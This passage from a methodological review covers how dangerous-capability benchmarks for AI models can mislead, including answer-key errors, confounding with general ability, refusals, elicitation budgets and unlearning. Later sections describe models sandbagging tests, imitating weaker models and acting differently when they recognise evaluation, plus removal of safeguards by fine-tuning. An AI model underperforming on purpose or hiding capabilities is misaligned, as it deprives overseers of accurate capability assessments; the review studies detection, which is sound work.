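Contamination mostly causes false alarms, so it is less of a problem for ruling out a capability than for ruling one in. It can also make newer models seem to have improved when the questions have only had more opportunities to appear in their training data.

### Wrong and ambiguous answers

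Errors in the answer key usually lower scores rather than raise them. If a fraction e of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that knows every correct answer will score only about 1 − e.

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors. In the virology section, 57% of the questions that reviewers checked had some error, and about 30% had the wrong answer marked as correct. A virologist who answered every question correctly would therefore score only about 70%. Li and colleagues' two models scored 52% and 57% on this section before unlearning, which is closer to that limit than the raw scores suggest. A model that often chooses the answers wrongly marked as correct has probably memorised the test.

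Difficult questions seem especially prone to such errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, experts reviewed questions that almost every model had failed and attributed many of the failures to ambiguous wording or multiple defensible answers, not to the depth of knowledge required.

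This complicates the advice to keep questions that every current model fails, since models may fail some of them only because the answer key is wrong. Experts should check those questions, and any that strong models fail more often than weak ones, before anyone relies on them.

VCT's exact-match scoring increases the risk. If each statement had a 5% chance of being wrongly marked, independently of the others, about 30% of seven-statement questions would contain at least one error, and a model that judged every statement correctly would fail all of those questions. Checking for agreement with experts would not help much to find the errors, since Reflection AI reports that experts scored only 21.1% on the text questions.

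The share of WMDP questions with wrong answer keys matters more as scores approach the maximum. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives biology scores from 78.1% to 86.4% for four open models. Without an estimate of that share, an evaluator can't tell how many of the roughly 14% of questions the best model missed reflect missing knowledge.

Poor wording distorts scores even when the answer key is correct. In the BenchMarker audit, models averaged 75% on questions that broke at least two of 19 rules for writing good questions, and 83% on the others. Removing the badly written questions moved some models by up to two places in the ranking, more than removing questions at random did. Attempts to improve a benchmark can also introduce new flaws. After a language model added options meant to be wrong to MMLU-Pro, the share of questions that BenchMarker flagged as having more than one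 correct answer rose from 10% to 22%.

### Free-response answers and automatic graders

Leaving out the options removes most of these shortcuts, but someone then has to grade the answers. Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching, in which the model writes an answer and a second model checks whether it means the same as a reference answer. On the mathematics problems, even a very small grader reached 0.97 on Scott's π, compared with 0.26 for multiple choice. A much larger grader without the reference answers reached only 0.72.

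The researchers then tested the method on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, using human grading as the standard. Answer matching agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Scores on GPQA-Diamond were more than 20% lower than with multiple choice, and some models changed rank. Grading cost little, partly because models wrote shorter responses when they weren't given answer options.

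This is strong evidence that multiple-choice scores overstate what models can produce unaided. It does not show that free-response scores predict uplift better, because the standard was still whether written answers were correct.

Converting an existing multiple-choice suite also takes more than deleting the options. More than half of the questions were dropped because they were too vague without the options or had several correct answers. The remaining questions were weighted more towards science and mathematics. A hazard suite that lost questions in the same way could stop covering whole steps in its threat model, and open-ended troubleshooting questions would probably be among the first removed.

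Some developers have written free-response biology tests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes a short-answer version of ProtocolQA that GPT-4o graded, and TroubleshootingBench, a new set for which experts introduced errors into real protocols and described the results. The released models scored about 0% on another set, which a language model graded against detailed rubrics, because they refused every question.

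Automatic graders also make errors. When capable models graded without a reference answer, more than 80% of their mistakes were wrong answers marked as correct. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool answer matching with vague or multiple answers. They suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, because a high score on answer matching alone would be suspicious.

An evaluator can correct for these errors by having experts grade a sample of the answers. If the grader accepts a share A of the correct answers and a share B of the wrong ones:

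True score = (observed score − B) / (A − B)

Suppose the grader accepts 95% of correct answers (A) and 10% of wrong ones (B). A model that is right 20% of the time will score 27%, and one that is right 80% of the time will score 78%. Lenient grading therefore inflates weak models' scores most and makes the gap between models look smaller. The correction for guessing uses the same formula, with A at 100% and B at 25%. The expert sample should include answers from the model under test because A and B may differ between models, particularly if one of them writes long, plausible answers that are wrong.

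## Separating hazardous knowledge from general ability

Even a suite with no shortcuts, contamination or wrong answers can mislead, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. The scores all reflect general ability. A high score on a hazard suite may therefore show only that the model is strong in general, which the evaluator might have learned from a mathematics test.

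### Correlation with general benchmarks

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how much well-known safety benchmarks measure general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation across the 12 benchmarks, and they used each model's value on it as its general ability score. They calculated the rank correlation between this score and the models' scores on each safety benchmark. For the 21 models with known or estimated training compute (the amount of calculation that went into training), they also correlated the safety benchmark scores with compute.

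| Benchmark | Correlation with general ability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| WMDP chemistry | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| GPQA | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Ren and colleagues score WMDP so that a higher score means a safer model, which makes their correlations negative. The table reverses the sign, so a positive correlation means that more capable models answer more WMDP questions correctly.

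Scores on all three parts of WMDP correlate more strongly with general ability than GPQA scores do, although Ren and colleagues classify GPQA as a test of general capabilities. Some of this correlation comes from overlapping content, because the 12 general benchmarks include MMLU and a set of medical exam questions, so the general ability score already contains some biology. Such overlap is less likely to explain the cybersecurity figure.

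In psychology, the jangle fallacy is the belief that two tests measure different things because they have different names. Ren and colleagues warn that some safety benchmarks can lead people into this mistake, but they interpret the WMDP result as showing that models' potential for use in weapons increases significantly as the models become more capable overall. The correlations fit that interpretation, but they would fit equally well if WMDP measured only a model's knowledge of science and computing.

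The paper also concludes that WMDP is not prone to safetywashing, its term for presenting gains in general ability as gains in safety. This is correct, because a more capable model looks more dangerous on WMDP, so a developer gains nothing by advertising the score. But resistance to safetywashing does not show that a benchmark measures the hazard well.

The correlations also depend on how different the models are. Ren and colleagues' models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, which is hundreds of times larger. Epoch AI warns of a similar problem with benchmark results that span many years, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. If a linear correlation were 0.88 across a wide range of models, it would fall to about 0.52 in a group whose general ability varied only a third as much, with the same scatter around the line. An evaluator comparing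 this year's leading models therefore can't assume that general ability predicts their WMDP scores as closely as the table suggests.

### Partial correlation

A suite could predict the results of an uplift trial merely because strong models do well at both. Partial correlation estimates how closely the two would agree among models of equal general ability. With S for the suite, C for the criterion and G for general ability, the formula is:

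Partial correlation of S and C = (r_SC − r_SG × r_CG) / √((1 − r_SG²) × (1 − r_CG²))

In an invented example, the suite and the criterion correlate at 0.80, the suite and general ability at 0.90, and the criterion and general ability at 0.85. The partial correlation between the suite and the criterion, controlling for general ability, is then (0.80 − 0.90 × 0.85) / √((1 − 0.90²)(1 − 0.85²)), which is about 0.035 / 0.230, or 0.15.

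In this example, the general benchmarks predict the criterion better than the hazard suite does. They explain 72.3% of the variation in the criterion, and adding the suite raises this to 72.9%. Without this comparison, the 0.80 would look like strong evidence of predictive validity.

The partial correlation of 0.15 is also sensitive to small changes in the correlation between suite and criterion. It would rise to 0.37 if that correlation were 0.85 and fall slightly below zero if it were 0.75. With 20 independent models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.15 would run from about −0.32 to 0.57. An evaluator would need about 170 independent models to distinguish 0.15 from zero, and more if some came from the same family.

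A noisy measure of general ability corrects too little. Suppose the suite and the criterion shared only general ability, so that the true partial correlation was zero. If the measure had a reliability of 0.80, the calculated partial correlation would still be about 0.40, which someone could easily mistake for evidence of a specific hazard. The correction is too large when the measure includes the hazardous subject. Adjusting a biology suite for MMLU, for instance, removes some of the virology knowledge the suite is meant to detect. Tests of mathematics and coding would be a safer control for a biology suite, though a poor one for a cybersecurity suite.

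### A partial correlation of 0.72 from agent safety

Wang and colleagues used partial correlation in their audit of agent-safety benchmarks. The audit concerns safe behaviour rather than hazardous capability, so a model that could help build a weapon but always refused would do well on most of these benchmarks. The audit is still a useful example of applying the method to real models.

The study measured general knowledge as the average of each model's standardised MMLU and GPQA scores. It adjusted for general knowledge by ranking the models on each measure, predicting the ranks on two safety measures from the general-knowledge rank, and correlating the prediction errors. The largest of these partial correlations was 0.72 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97), between AgentHarm and a jailbreak test, among 19 models from eight organisations. The jailbreak test gave each model 50 forbidden requests under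 three prompts designed to defeat its refusals.

This is weak evidence that AgentHarm measures safety in general. Both tests score whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so they should agree. The interval includes both a slight relationship and a nearly perfect one. Two models are missing because they could not complete AgentHarm's tool-using tasks. When Wang and colleagues tried every possible pair of scores for those two, the estimate ranged from 0.46 to 0.78. The interval included zero when both models were given high safety scores. The researchers also planned later stages after seeing earlier results, and they treat the whole analysis as exploratory.

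The jailbreak results also contained little general ability to remove. General knowledge correlated at 0.08 with the jailbreak results, 0.60 with success on ordinary tasks, and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. On an expanded set of about 40 models, the −0.44 shrank to −0.16 and the 0.08 rose to 0.34, though chance alone could have produced changes of that size.

MMLU and GPQA test knowledge, not planning or tool use, so two measures, such as a hazard suite and a long simulated attack, could still correlate after adjusting for their scores because some models are better agents. Wang and colleagues calculated that their comparison with task success had an 80% chance of detecting a true partial correlation of about 0.62. A study of a hazard suite with 20 models would therefore probably miss a moderate relationship, and a result near zero wouldn't prove that the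 suite adds nothing.

### Factor models

Partial correlation requires the evaluator to choose a measure of general ability in advance. A factor model instead looks for the abilities that best explain the pattern of scores across many tasks:

Score on a task = (loading 1 × factor 1) + (loading 2 × factor 2) + … + error

A factor is an estimated ability, and a loading is how strongly the task depends on it. The error term covers effects specific to the task, such as confusing instructions.

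Researchers can check a hazard suite for a pattern that Kearns describes for mathematics. Scores on two mathematics benchmarks should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and more closely than either correlates with scores on a history quiz (discriminant validity). If they don't, researchers have no grounds for treating mathematical ability as separate from doing well on benchmarks. By the same reasoning, scores on WMDP biology and VCT should correlate more closely with each other than with scores on tests of law or common sense.

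Published factor studies disagree about how many abilities language models have. According to Kearns, Burnell and colleagues found three factors among 29 models, while Ilić and Gignac found one dominant factor accounting for 65.6% of the variation among 591. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to test sets that cover too few of the relevant abilities. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports one large component, a second of borderline significance, and others that look like noise. The second seems to separate models good at agentic tasks from those better at vision and mathematics. If it is real, it could matter for cybersecurity, where an attacker's model has to carry out many steps with tools.

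Kearns suspected that the dominant factor was only a stand-in for model size. To test this, he analysed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 reasoning tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. In an ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. He then fitted a "structured" model, which let the factors depend on the number of parameters in each open model and converted the scores to a logistic scale like the one in item response theory. Two factors of similar size replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41% and 36% of the shared variation, and a third accounted for 14%.

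Kearns concludes that the dominant factor is an illusion, revealed by accounting for size, but in his own results the change to a logistic scale produced nearly all of the split. With that scale alone, and no information about size, the three largest factors had shares of 41%, 37% and 14%. Size also explained only 12% to 52% of the variation on individual tasks. Removing its effect lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so scores on different tasks were still substantially correlated among models of the same size.

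The structured model predicted scores on unseen tasks somewhat better than the main alternative, but the gain was not statistically significant. None of the 19 tasks came from a hazard suite. The study is relevant here mainly because it shows that the size of the "general" factor can depend on how the scores are scaled. Anyone who claims to have found, or ruled out, a separate factor for hazardous knowledge should check that the result holds when the scores are scaled differently.

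### When general ability is part of the hazard

General ability may itself create the hazard, because an attacker needs a model that can plan, notice mistakes and apply knowledge to an unfamiliar problem. If stronger models are more dangerous for these reasons, statistically adjusting test scores for general ability removes real signal along with the confound.

Adjusting a correlation for a third variable can remove a coincidence or part of a real cause, and the calculation doesn't show which. For example, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better. Adjusting for age correctly removes this correlation, since big feet don't help anyone read. Vocabulary also grows with age, so adjusting for age weakens its correlation with reading too, even though children need vocabulary to read. A general factor doesn't help distinguish the two cases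 because, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) points out, "general intelligence" in psychology describes correlations between abilities.

The distinction hardly matters for some decisions. An evaluator screening ordinary general-purpose models wants to know which are likely to be hazardous, whatever the reason. In the invented figures above, the suite's usefulness for this purpose depends on its correlation of 0.80 with the criterion. The partial correlation of 0.15 doesn't make the suite a worse screen, but it does mean that general benchmarks would screen these models equally well. A low WMDP score from an ordinary small model is still good evidence that the model can't help much, even if the score is low because the model is weak at everything.

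The distinction matters a great deal when someone has altered a model's knowledge of one subject. General benchmarks would miss the change if fine-tuning a model on virology did not improve its mathematics, or if filtering or unlearning did not worsen it, as may happen. Evaluators must then rely on the part of the suite's score that general ability does not explain, which they can hardly measure by studying ordinary models.

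Separating hazardous knowledge from general ability also matters for certain claims about ordinary models, such as the claim that one developer's models are more hazardous than a rival's equally strong ones, or that hazardous knowledge is growing faster than other knowledge. A rising WMDP score by itself supports neither claim.

The simplest remedy is to compare an altered model with the model it came from, as the filtering and unlearning experiments on WMDP did. This holds general ability nearly constant, so those experiments are better evidence that WMDP measures something specific than any correlation across unrelated models. Ren and colleagues caution that later researchers have ignored past rules about holding the model constant.

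Where the original model is unavailable, an evaluator can compare a model's score on the proxy test with the score its general ability predicts. Suppose ordinary models that score 70% on a set of general benchmarks average 74% on WMDP biology, with a standard deviation of 4 points. A model with the same general score that gets 86% on WMDP biology is three standard deviations above the prediction, probably because of specialised training or contamination. A model that gets 62% is three standard deviations below, which could be due to filtering, unlearning or a failure to bring out what the model knows.

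### Matched harmless questions

General benchmarks differ from a hazard suite in subject, difficulty and format all at once, so a gap between the two is hard to interpret. A better control is a set of harmless questions from the same field, in the same format and equally hard for ordinary models. The evaluator gives both sets to each model and compares the gaps. These results are invented:

| Model | Hazard-related questions | Matched harmless questions | Gap |
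|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 72% | 74% | −2 |
| Stronger ordinary model | 84% | 86% | −2 |
| Filtered model | 48% | 73% | −25 |
| Model fine-tuned on virology | 86% | 75% | +11 |

The gap distinguishes the two altered models from the ordinary ones, even though the fine-tuned model scores almost the same as the stronger ordinary model on the hazard questions. It does not rank the models by danger, because the two ordinary models have the same gap and the stronger one is probably more useful to an attacker. With 200 questions in each set, each gap would have a 95% interval of about ±7 to 9 points, so small differences between gaps could easily be due to chance.

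Ren and colleagues made two comparisons of this kind with other benchmarks. AdvGLUE adds typos and misleading wording to ordinary language tasks to test robustness. Its scores had a correlation of 0.66 with general ability, compared with 0.62 for the unaltered tasks, so the changes did not make the test more distinct from general ability. BBQ, a test of social bias, has ambiguous questions and versions with enough context to settle the answer. Scores on the ambiguous questions had a correlation of −0.37 with general ability, compared with 0.77 for the others. The apparent similarity of two sets of questions therefore does not show whether they measure the same thing.

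The choice of control questions determines what the evaluator can learn. Unlearning lowered scores on harmless virology questions about as much as on WMDP, so comparing WMDP with harmless virology would have shown almost no gap, while comparing it with college biology would have shown a large one. An evaluator could measure how narrow the change was by using several control sets at increasing distances from the hazard. For a biological suite, these could be harmless virology, the rest of biology, and chemistry or physics.

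### Harmless questions as a stand-in

Some evaluators use harmless questions in place of hazardous ones instead of as a control. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, wanted to know how much more dangerous an open model becomes when a user removes its safeguards. A direct measurement would need realistic dangerous requests with expert answers. The researchers knew of no such set, so they multiplied two other measurements:

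Effective dangerous capability = accuracy on WMDP × share of dangerous requests that the model complies with

For the first term, they took the most probable of the four answer letters as the model's answer, so that a refusal could not lower the score. For the second term, they generated 1,111 open-ended requests about biological, chemical and cyber attacks, without answers, and used a language model to classify whether each response complied.

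In the Llama 3 family, accuracy on WMDP biology rose from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, while the versions without safeguards complied with up to 95%. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap between safeguarded and unsafeguarded models widens with model size.

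Since each model is its own control, general ability can't explain the jump in compliance, but it could explain most of the widening. Larger models know more about nearly everything, and a set of questions about European history would probably have produced a similar curve. This is an objection to treating the curve as evidence that dangerous knowledge in particular grows with size, but not to using it to decide whether to release a large model's weights, if general ability adds to the hazard. The researchers say that the toolkit would benefit from more tests of general capabilities, which would help separate general ability from dangerous knowledge.

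The formula also gives credit for guessing, so a model that guessed every answer and complied with every request would get 0.25. Correcting WMDP for guessing lowers the smallest Llama model's accuracy from 55% to 40% and the largest one's from 85% to 80%, so the largest appears to have twice the smallest one's knowledge instead of one and a half times. Multiplying also assumes that compliance and knowledge are unrelated. If a model could answer half of the questions correctly and complied with half of the requests, the product would be 0.25, but the share of requests that got a correct and compliant response could be anything from 0 to 0.5.

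A model can also be damaged without losing accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning to remove the safeguards lowered the rated quality of answers to harmless trivia questions, typically by 10 to 30 points, while WMDP accuracy stayed about the same. Written answers to dangerous requests may have deteriorated too. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure will be too high if models answer dangerous questions less well than harmless ones.

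A test of harmless knowledge can stand in for a test of hazardous knowledge because both kinds of knowledge rise with general ability in ordinary models. The proxy therefore depends on general ability, which is a confound elsewhere. If a developer removed only the most hazardous papers from the training data, the model could still score high on the proxy and cause a false alarm. A model fine-tuned on those same papers could learn the hazardous details with hardly any change in its score, and an evaluator who relied on the proxy would clear it.

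## Finding scores that are too low

An evaluator can also clear a hazardous model because the model's answers don't reflect its knowledge. The model may refuse to answer, the test conditions may not suit it, earlier training may have hidden the knowledge, or the model may underperform on purpose. Each of these lowers the suite's sensitivity, which makes a low score weaker evidence that the model lacks the hazardous capability.

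### Refusals

Suppose a model takes a test of 200 four-choice questions, refuses 60 and answers 105 of the other 140 correctly. Its score depends on how the evaluator treats the refusals.

| Treatment of the 60 refusals | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 105/200 | 52.5% |
| Leave them out | 105/140 | 75% |
| Count them as correct | 165/200 | 82.5% |

With a cut-off of 60%, the evaluator would clear the model on the first score and flag it on the second. The 75% assumes that the model knows the refused questions as well as the others, which is doubtful because a model will probably refuse the questions that look most dangerous, and those may be harder or easier than the rest. From these answers alone, the evaluator can conclude only that the model knows the answers to between 52.5% and 82.5% of the questions. This range is as wide as the refusal rate, so more questions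 of the same kind would not narrow it.

The strict score of 52.5% also isn't comparable with the score of a model that never refuses. If this model had to answer every question and guessed at random on the 60 it refused, it would get about 15 of them right, which would raise its score to 60%.

A useful report therefore gives the number of refusals, the accuracy on the answered questions and both limits of the range for each step of the threat model. Separate figures are needed because a model that refuses nearly every question about one step has barely been tested on that step. Evaluators should compare the upper limit with the cut-off to rule out a capability, and the lower limit to rule it in. In the example, neither conclusion is possible. Evaluators should also count refusals separately from answers that the scoring program could not read.

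Refusals can also hide growth in knowledge. Dombrowski and colleagues measured effective dangerous capability as accuracy multiplied by compliance. With safeguards in place, this measure stayed roughly constant across most sizes of Llama 3, while accuracy on WMDP biology rose by about 30 points over the same range. They call tests with safeguards a misleading guide to the harm from open models, because users can remove the safeguards. If a company keeps the weights to itself, the same test indicates what its customers can get, but only until someone finds a way round the safeguards.

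On multiple-choice questions, an evaluator can avoid the problem by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the four answer letters, as Dombrowski and colleagues did. This requires access to those probabilities, and it gives a reasoning model no chance to work through the question first. The method can't be used on questions with written answers.

Evaluators therefore ask developers for a version without safeguards, often called a "helpful-only" model. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss scored zero on one set of written biology questions because it refused them all, so the score did not measure its knowledge. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that a version OpenAI trained to stop refusing and to do better at biology passed the expert baseline of about 20%. The released model rarely refused on the paper's other biology tests, which were less openly dangerous,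 so refusals are less likely to lower scores on suites like WMDP than on open-ended questions.

Removing safeguards can damage a model. Of the two methods Dombrowski and colleagues tested, one used fine-tuning that worsened answers to harmless questions, and the other had little effect on quality. An evaluator should check that the helpful-only version answers harmless questions as well as the original does before trusting a low score from it.

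### Prompts, tools and budgets

A model that cooperates fully may still score below its ability if the evaluator gives it a poor prompt, no tools or too little time. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that if a claim about a model omits details of the elicitation, it describes only a test configuration. It cites Apollo Research, which tests AI models and has observed that those that fail with a simple prompt and no tools often succeed with better elicitation.

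The size of the gain depends on the subject. In biology, OpenAI attributed most of gpt-oss's improvement to removing refusals and to web browsing. The model did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that task. Asking the model the same question many times and taking the most common answer did not help on a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge.

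OpenAI's attempts to raise the model's cybersecurity scores had little effect. The original model never refused the cyber tasks, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Further training raised its score on professional-level hacking exercises slightly, within the margin of error, and none of the other methods OpenAI tried added more than four percentage points. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early. This looks like reasonable evidence that the low scores reflected this model's actual ability, although OpenAI acknowledges that it used simple tools and limited training data.

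Repeated attempts raise a different question, because the evaluator has to decide what counts as success. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, then:

Chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. An attacker can benefit from repeated attempts if they can check each result, for instance by running code against a private copy of the software. Someone asking about a failed experiment usually can't tell which of 20 different answers is right, so the single-attempt score is more relevant for them. OpenAI estimated that its model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional exercises. It considers this number of attempts feasible in a private test environment but a deterrent for attackers who want to stay unnoticed on live systems.

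The largest measured gains come from larger token budgets on long tasks. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and evaluators usually limit their number. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first, so a model may fail only because it ran out of tokens. In AISI's simulated network attack "The Last Ones", which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study by AISI and the security company Irregular, concludes that evaluators need large budgets to understand what recent models can do. The Decoder's news report *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* says that models solved about 8% of cyber tasks only when given more than 10 million tokens,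 and some only with 50 million.

These budgets are 4 to 20 times the 2.5 million tokens that AISI allows on its suite of short cyber tasks. The cap matters less for the strongest models on that suite, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which succeeded on nearly all of the suite's longest tasks despite it.

Other results show that more tokens don't always help. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Doubling its limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens barely changed its success rate. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that Cybench scores rose with spending, but on a second security benchmark the best model used roughly a tenth as many tokens as some other models. Running out of tokens is therefore a reason to retest a model with a higher limit, but it doesn't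 prove that the model would have succeeded.

*Beyond Success Rate* favors measuring the effect of a budget by calculating what a completed run would have scored under a lower limit. This keeps the model and its attempt the same, but it can't show what the model would have scored under a higher limit. An evaluator who wants to rule out a capability should keep raising the budget until the score levels off, and should be cautious if it levels off over only one doubling. None of these studies tested a quiz like WMDP. Larger budgets would probably add much less there, because a model mostly either knows a fact or doesn't.

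Fine-tuning can bring out more of a model's capability than prompting, but it can also make a test invalid. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss on data that included the WMDP biology and chemistry questions, so the fine-tuned model's WMDP score would mostly have reflected practice on those questions. Evaluators need to keep the questions they use for elicitation separate from those they use for scoring. Comparisons between models also require equal elicitation effort. OpenAI did not fine-tune the competing open models in the same way, and acknowledges that it therefore underestimated their worst-case capabilities.

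### Documents supplied during use

Filtering most text on a subject out of a model's training data leaves the model ignorant of that subject, but it may still be able to help with it when given relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with the 1,000 questions that a language model had written for them, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. The models saw only the question and the options in the "closed-book" version, and also saw the abstract in the "open-book" version. The filtered models performed well on the open-book version.

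A low closed-book score is therefore evidence about what a model can recall, not about what it could do with a search engine or a folder of papers. The instructions for the open-book test asked for questions that a non-expert would find trivial with the abstract at hand. The test therefore shows that filtered models can answer questions about a text they are given, but not that they could find the right paper or combine many papers into a plan. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a person with the same search tool could look up the information directly, so the model would add little uplift.

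An evaluator should report a filtered model's scores both with and without documents. If the score is low without them and high with them, the remaining risk depends mainly on how easily an attacker could get the documents and whether the model understands them better than the attacker would.

### Knowledge hidden by unlearning

Unlearning lowered Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP biology from 65.5% to 29.3%. Corrected for guessing, the score fell from 54% to 6%, so the model appears to have lost almost nine tenths of its knowledge. But the score alone can't show whether the model lost the knowledge or just stopped using it in its answers.

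Li and colleagues ran two checks for this problem. They trained simple classifiers to read the correct answers from the model's internal activity, and these did only slightly better than chance. They also tried to force answers out of a second unlearned model, Yi-34B, on one biology question and one cybersecurity question, and got only gibberish. They concluded that their method did not merely hide the information. But a simple classifier can only find knowledge stored in a simple form, and two questions are a very small sample.

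Later evidence is less favourable to unlearning. *REBEL* (2026) tested versions of Llama 3 that had undergone several kinds of unlearning and scored close to 25% on WMDP. Much of the supposedly deleted knowledge was recoverable, and the paper calls current unlearning superficial. The models and most of the methods differed from those Li and colleagues used, so the result doesn't directly overturn their checks on their own models. However, O'Brien and colleagues' review of earlier work also describes unlearning as vulnerable to attack and hard to evaluate.

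Data filtering held up much better in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments. The filtered models kept scoring low through far more tampering than models with safeguards added after training could withstand. Further training on harmless data did not change the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid one of the added safeguards. An evaluator who sees a score near chance should therefore ask how the model got it. Li and colleagues infer a lack of knowledge from a low score, which is reasonable if the model never saw the material but much weaker if it learned the material and was then trained to suppress it.

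This also makes the unlearning results weaker evidence for WMDP's validity, because a model's score may fall when its answers change but its knowledge does not.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model is "sandbagging" when it conceals its ability during a test. A developer could train a model to do this, a flawed training method could cause it by accident, or a model could do it to avoid the consequences of a high score. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes work by van der Weij and colleagues, who showed that frontier models can do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their general performance. It also cites work by Meinke and colleagues in which some models underperformed without being told to, though in scenarios the researchers constructed.

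A comparison with general benchmarks would reveal a gap in such a model, but filtering or unlearning could leave the same gap.

A score well below chance on a multiple-choice test suggests that the test-taker recognises the correct answers and avoids them. Examiners in clinical psychology use this check to detect people who exaggerate memory problems. Someone who guesses on 100 four-choice questions will get about 25 right, and will get 17 or fewer less than 5% of the time. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried the check on small language models instructed to underperform. The models favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers, so their scores did not fall below chance in the expected way.

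The follow-up on option order found that Llama-3-8B had also complied by choosing answers mostly based on their position. Shuffling the options can expose that pattern. But the paper acknowledges that a sufficiently sophisticated model could imitate both the accuracy and the answer pattern of a weaker one. A model that deliberately scored 50% instead of 80% would also pass the below-chance test.

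Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran the most demanding of these tests in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests, and gave some of the five odd but harmless habits to confuse the investigators. The team could switch the hidden ability back on in the two underperforming models, which proved that they still had it. A second team had to identify those two without knowing how the models were trained.

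In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagging all three honest ones. The underperforming models had learned to imitate a weaker model, so their wrong answers looked natural. Measurements of internal activity gave a correct warning about one model, but the harmless habits set off false alarms.

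In the second phase, the investigators could also train the models. Training on a single correct example from the same test restored the full performance of every underperforming model. It also raised the scores of some models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score did not prove sandbagging. The investigators still classified only two of the five models correctly.

The second result is more encouraging for rule-out than the team's record suggests, because an evaluator who wants to know whether a model is hazardous needs its full score and doesn't need to know why the first score was low. However, training on other tests did not work, so the example has to come from the suite itself. Taylor and colleagues also warn that their models may be easier to restore than a model that underperforms without being made to. They built all the final models from one base model and used only tests with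 clear correct answers. Because they had ten models across the trial run and the final game, they don't claim a detection rate.

### Awareness of being tested

A model could also behave differently because it recognises a test, even if it isn't planning to fail. A hazard suite is probably easy to recognise, since few real users send hundreds of four-choice questions in a row. The evaluator needs to know whether recognising the test changes the model's answers.

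The evidence so far is mixed, and most of it concerns safety behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews research in which models reacted more to signs of a safety test than to signs of a capability test. This is mildly reassuring for knowledge quizzes, although a quiz about pathogens may look like both kinds of test. Another study in the review, by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, found that open reasoning models' written remarks about being tested had little effect on their benchmark results.

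However, a model's knowledge of evaluations can affect its score even when its written reasoning doesn't mention them. The review also covers an experiment in which researchers trained models on invented documents describing how evaluations work. The models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks without ever mentioning a test, so an evaluator who only searched the reasoning for phrases such as "this is an evaluation" would have missed the change.

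An evaluator also cannot rely on one overall measure of awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several measures across 37 open models and found at least three weakly related traits. The models' ability to identify tests mostly reflected their sensitivity to benchmark formats. A model could therefore rank high on test identification because it recognises the format of a quiz, which would not show that it answers quizzes dishonestly.

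The hardest model to detect is a capable one that imitates a weaker model on every test and never writes down why. The first phase of Taylor and colleagues' game suggests that evaluators who can't train the model would probably miss it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability, and later work on detection gives no good reason to change that conclusion.

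### An order of checks

When a model scores low, the evaluator should start with the checks that need the fewest resources and stop once one raises the score to the cut-off, because the evaluator can then no longer use the suite to clear the model.

| Check | What a score that stays low rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Count every refusal as correct | Refusals as the reason for the low score | Wrong answers from a model that could do better |
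| 2. Test a version without safeguards | Most effects of refusal training, including vague answers | Damage from removing the safeguards |
| 3. Vary the prompts, tools, attempts and budget until the score levels off | Failures due to the settings tried | Better settings that nobody tried |
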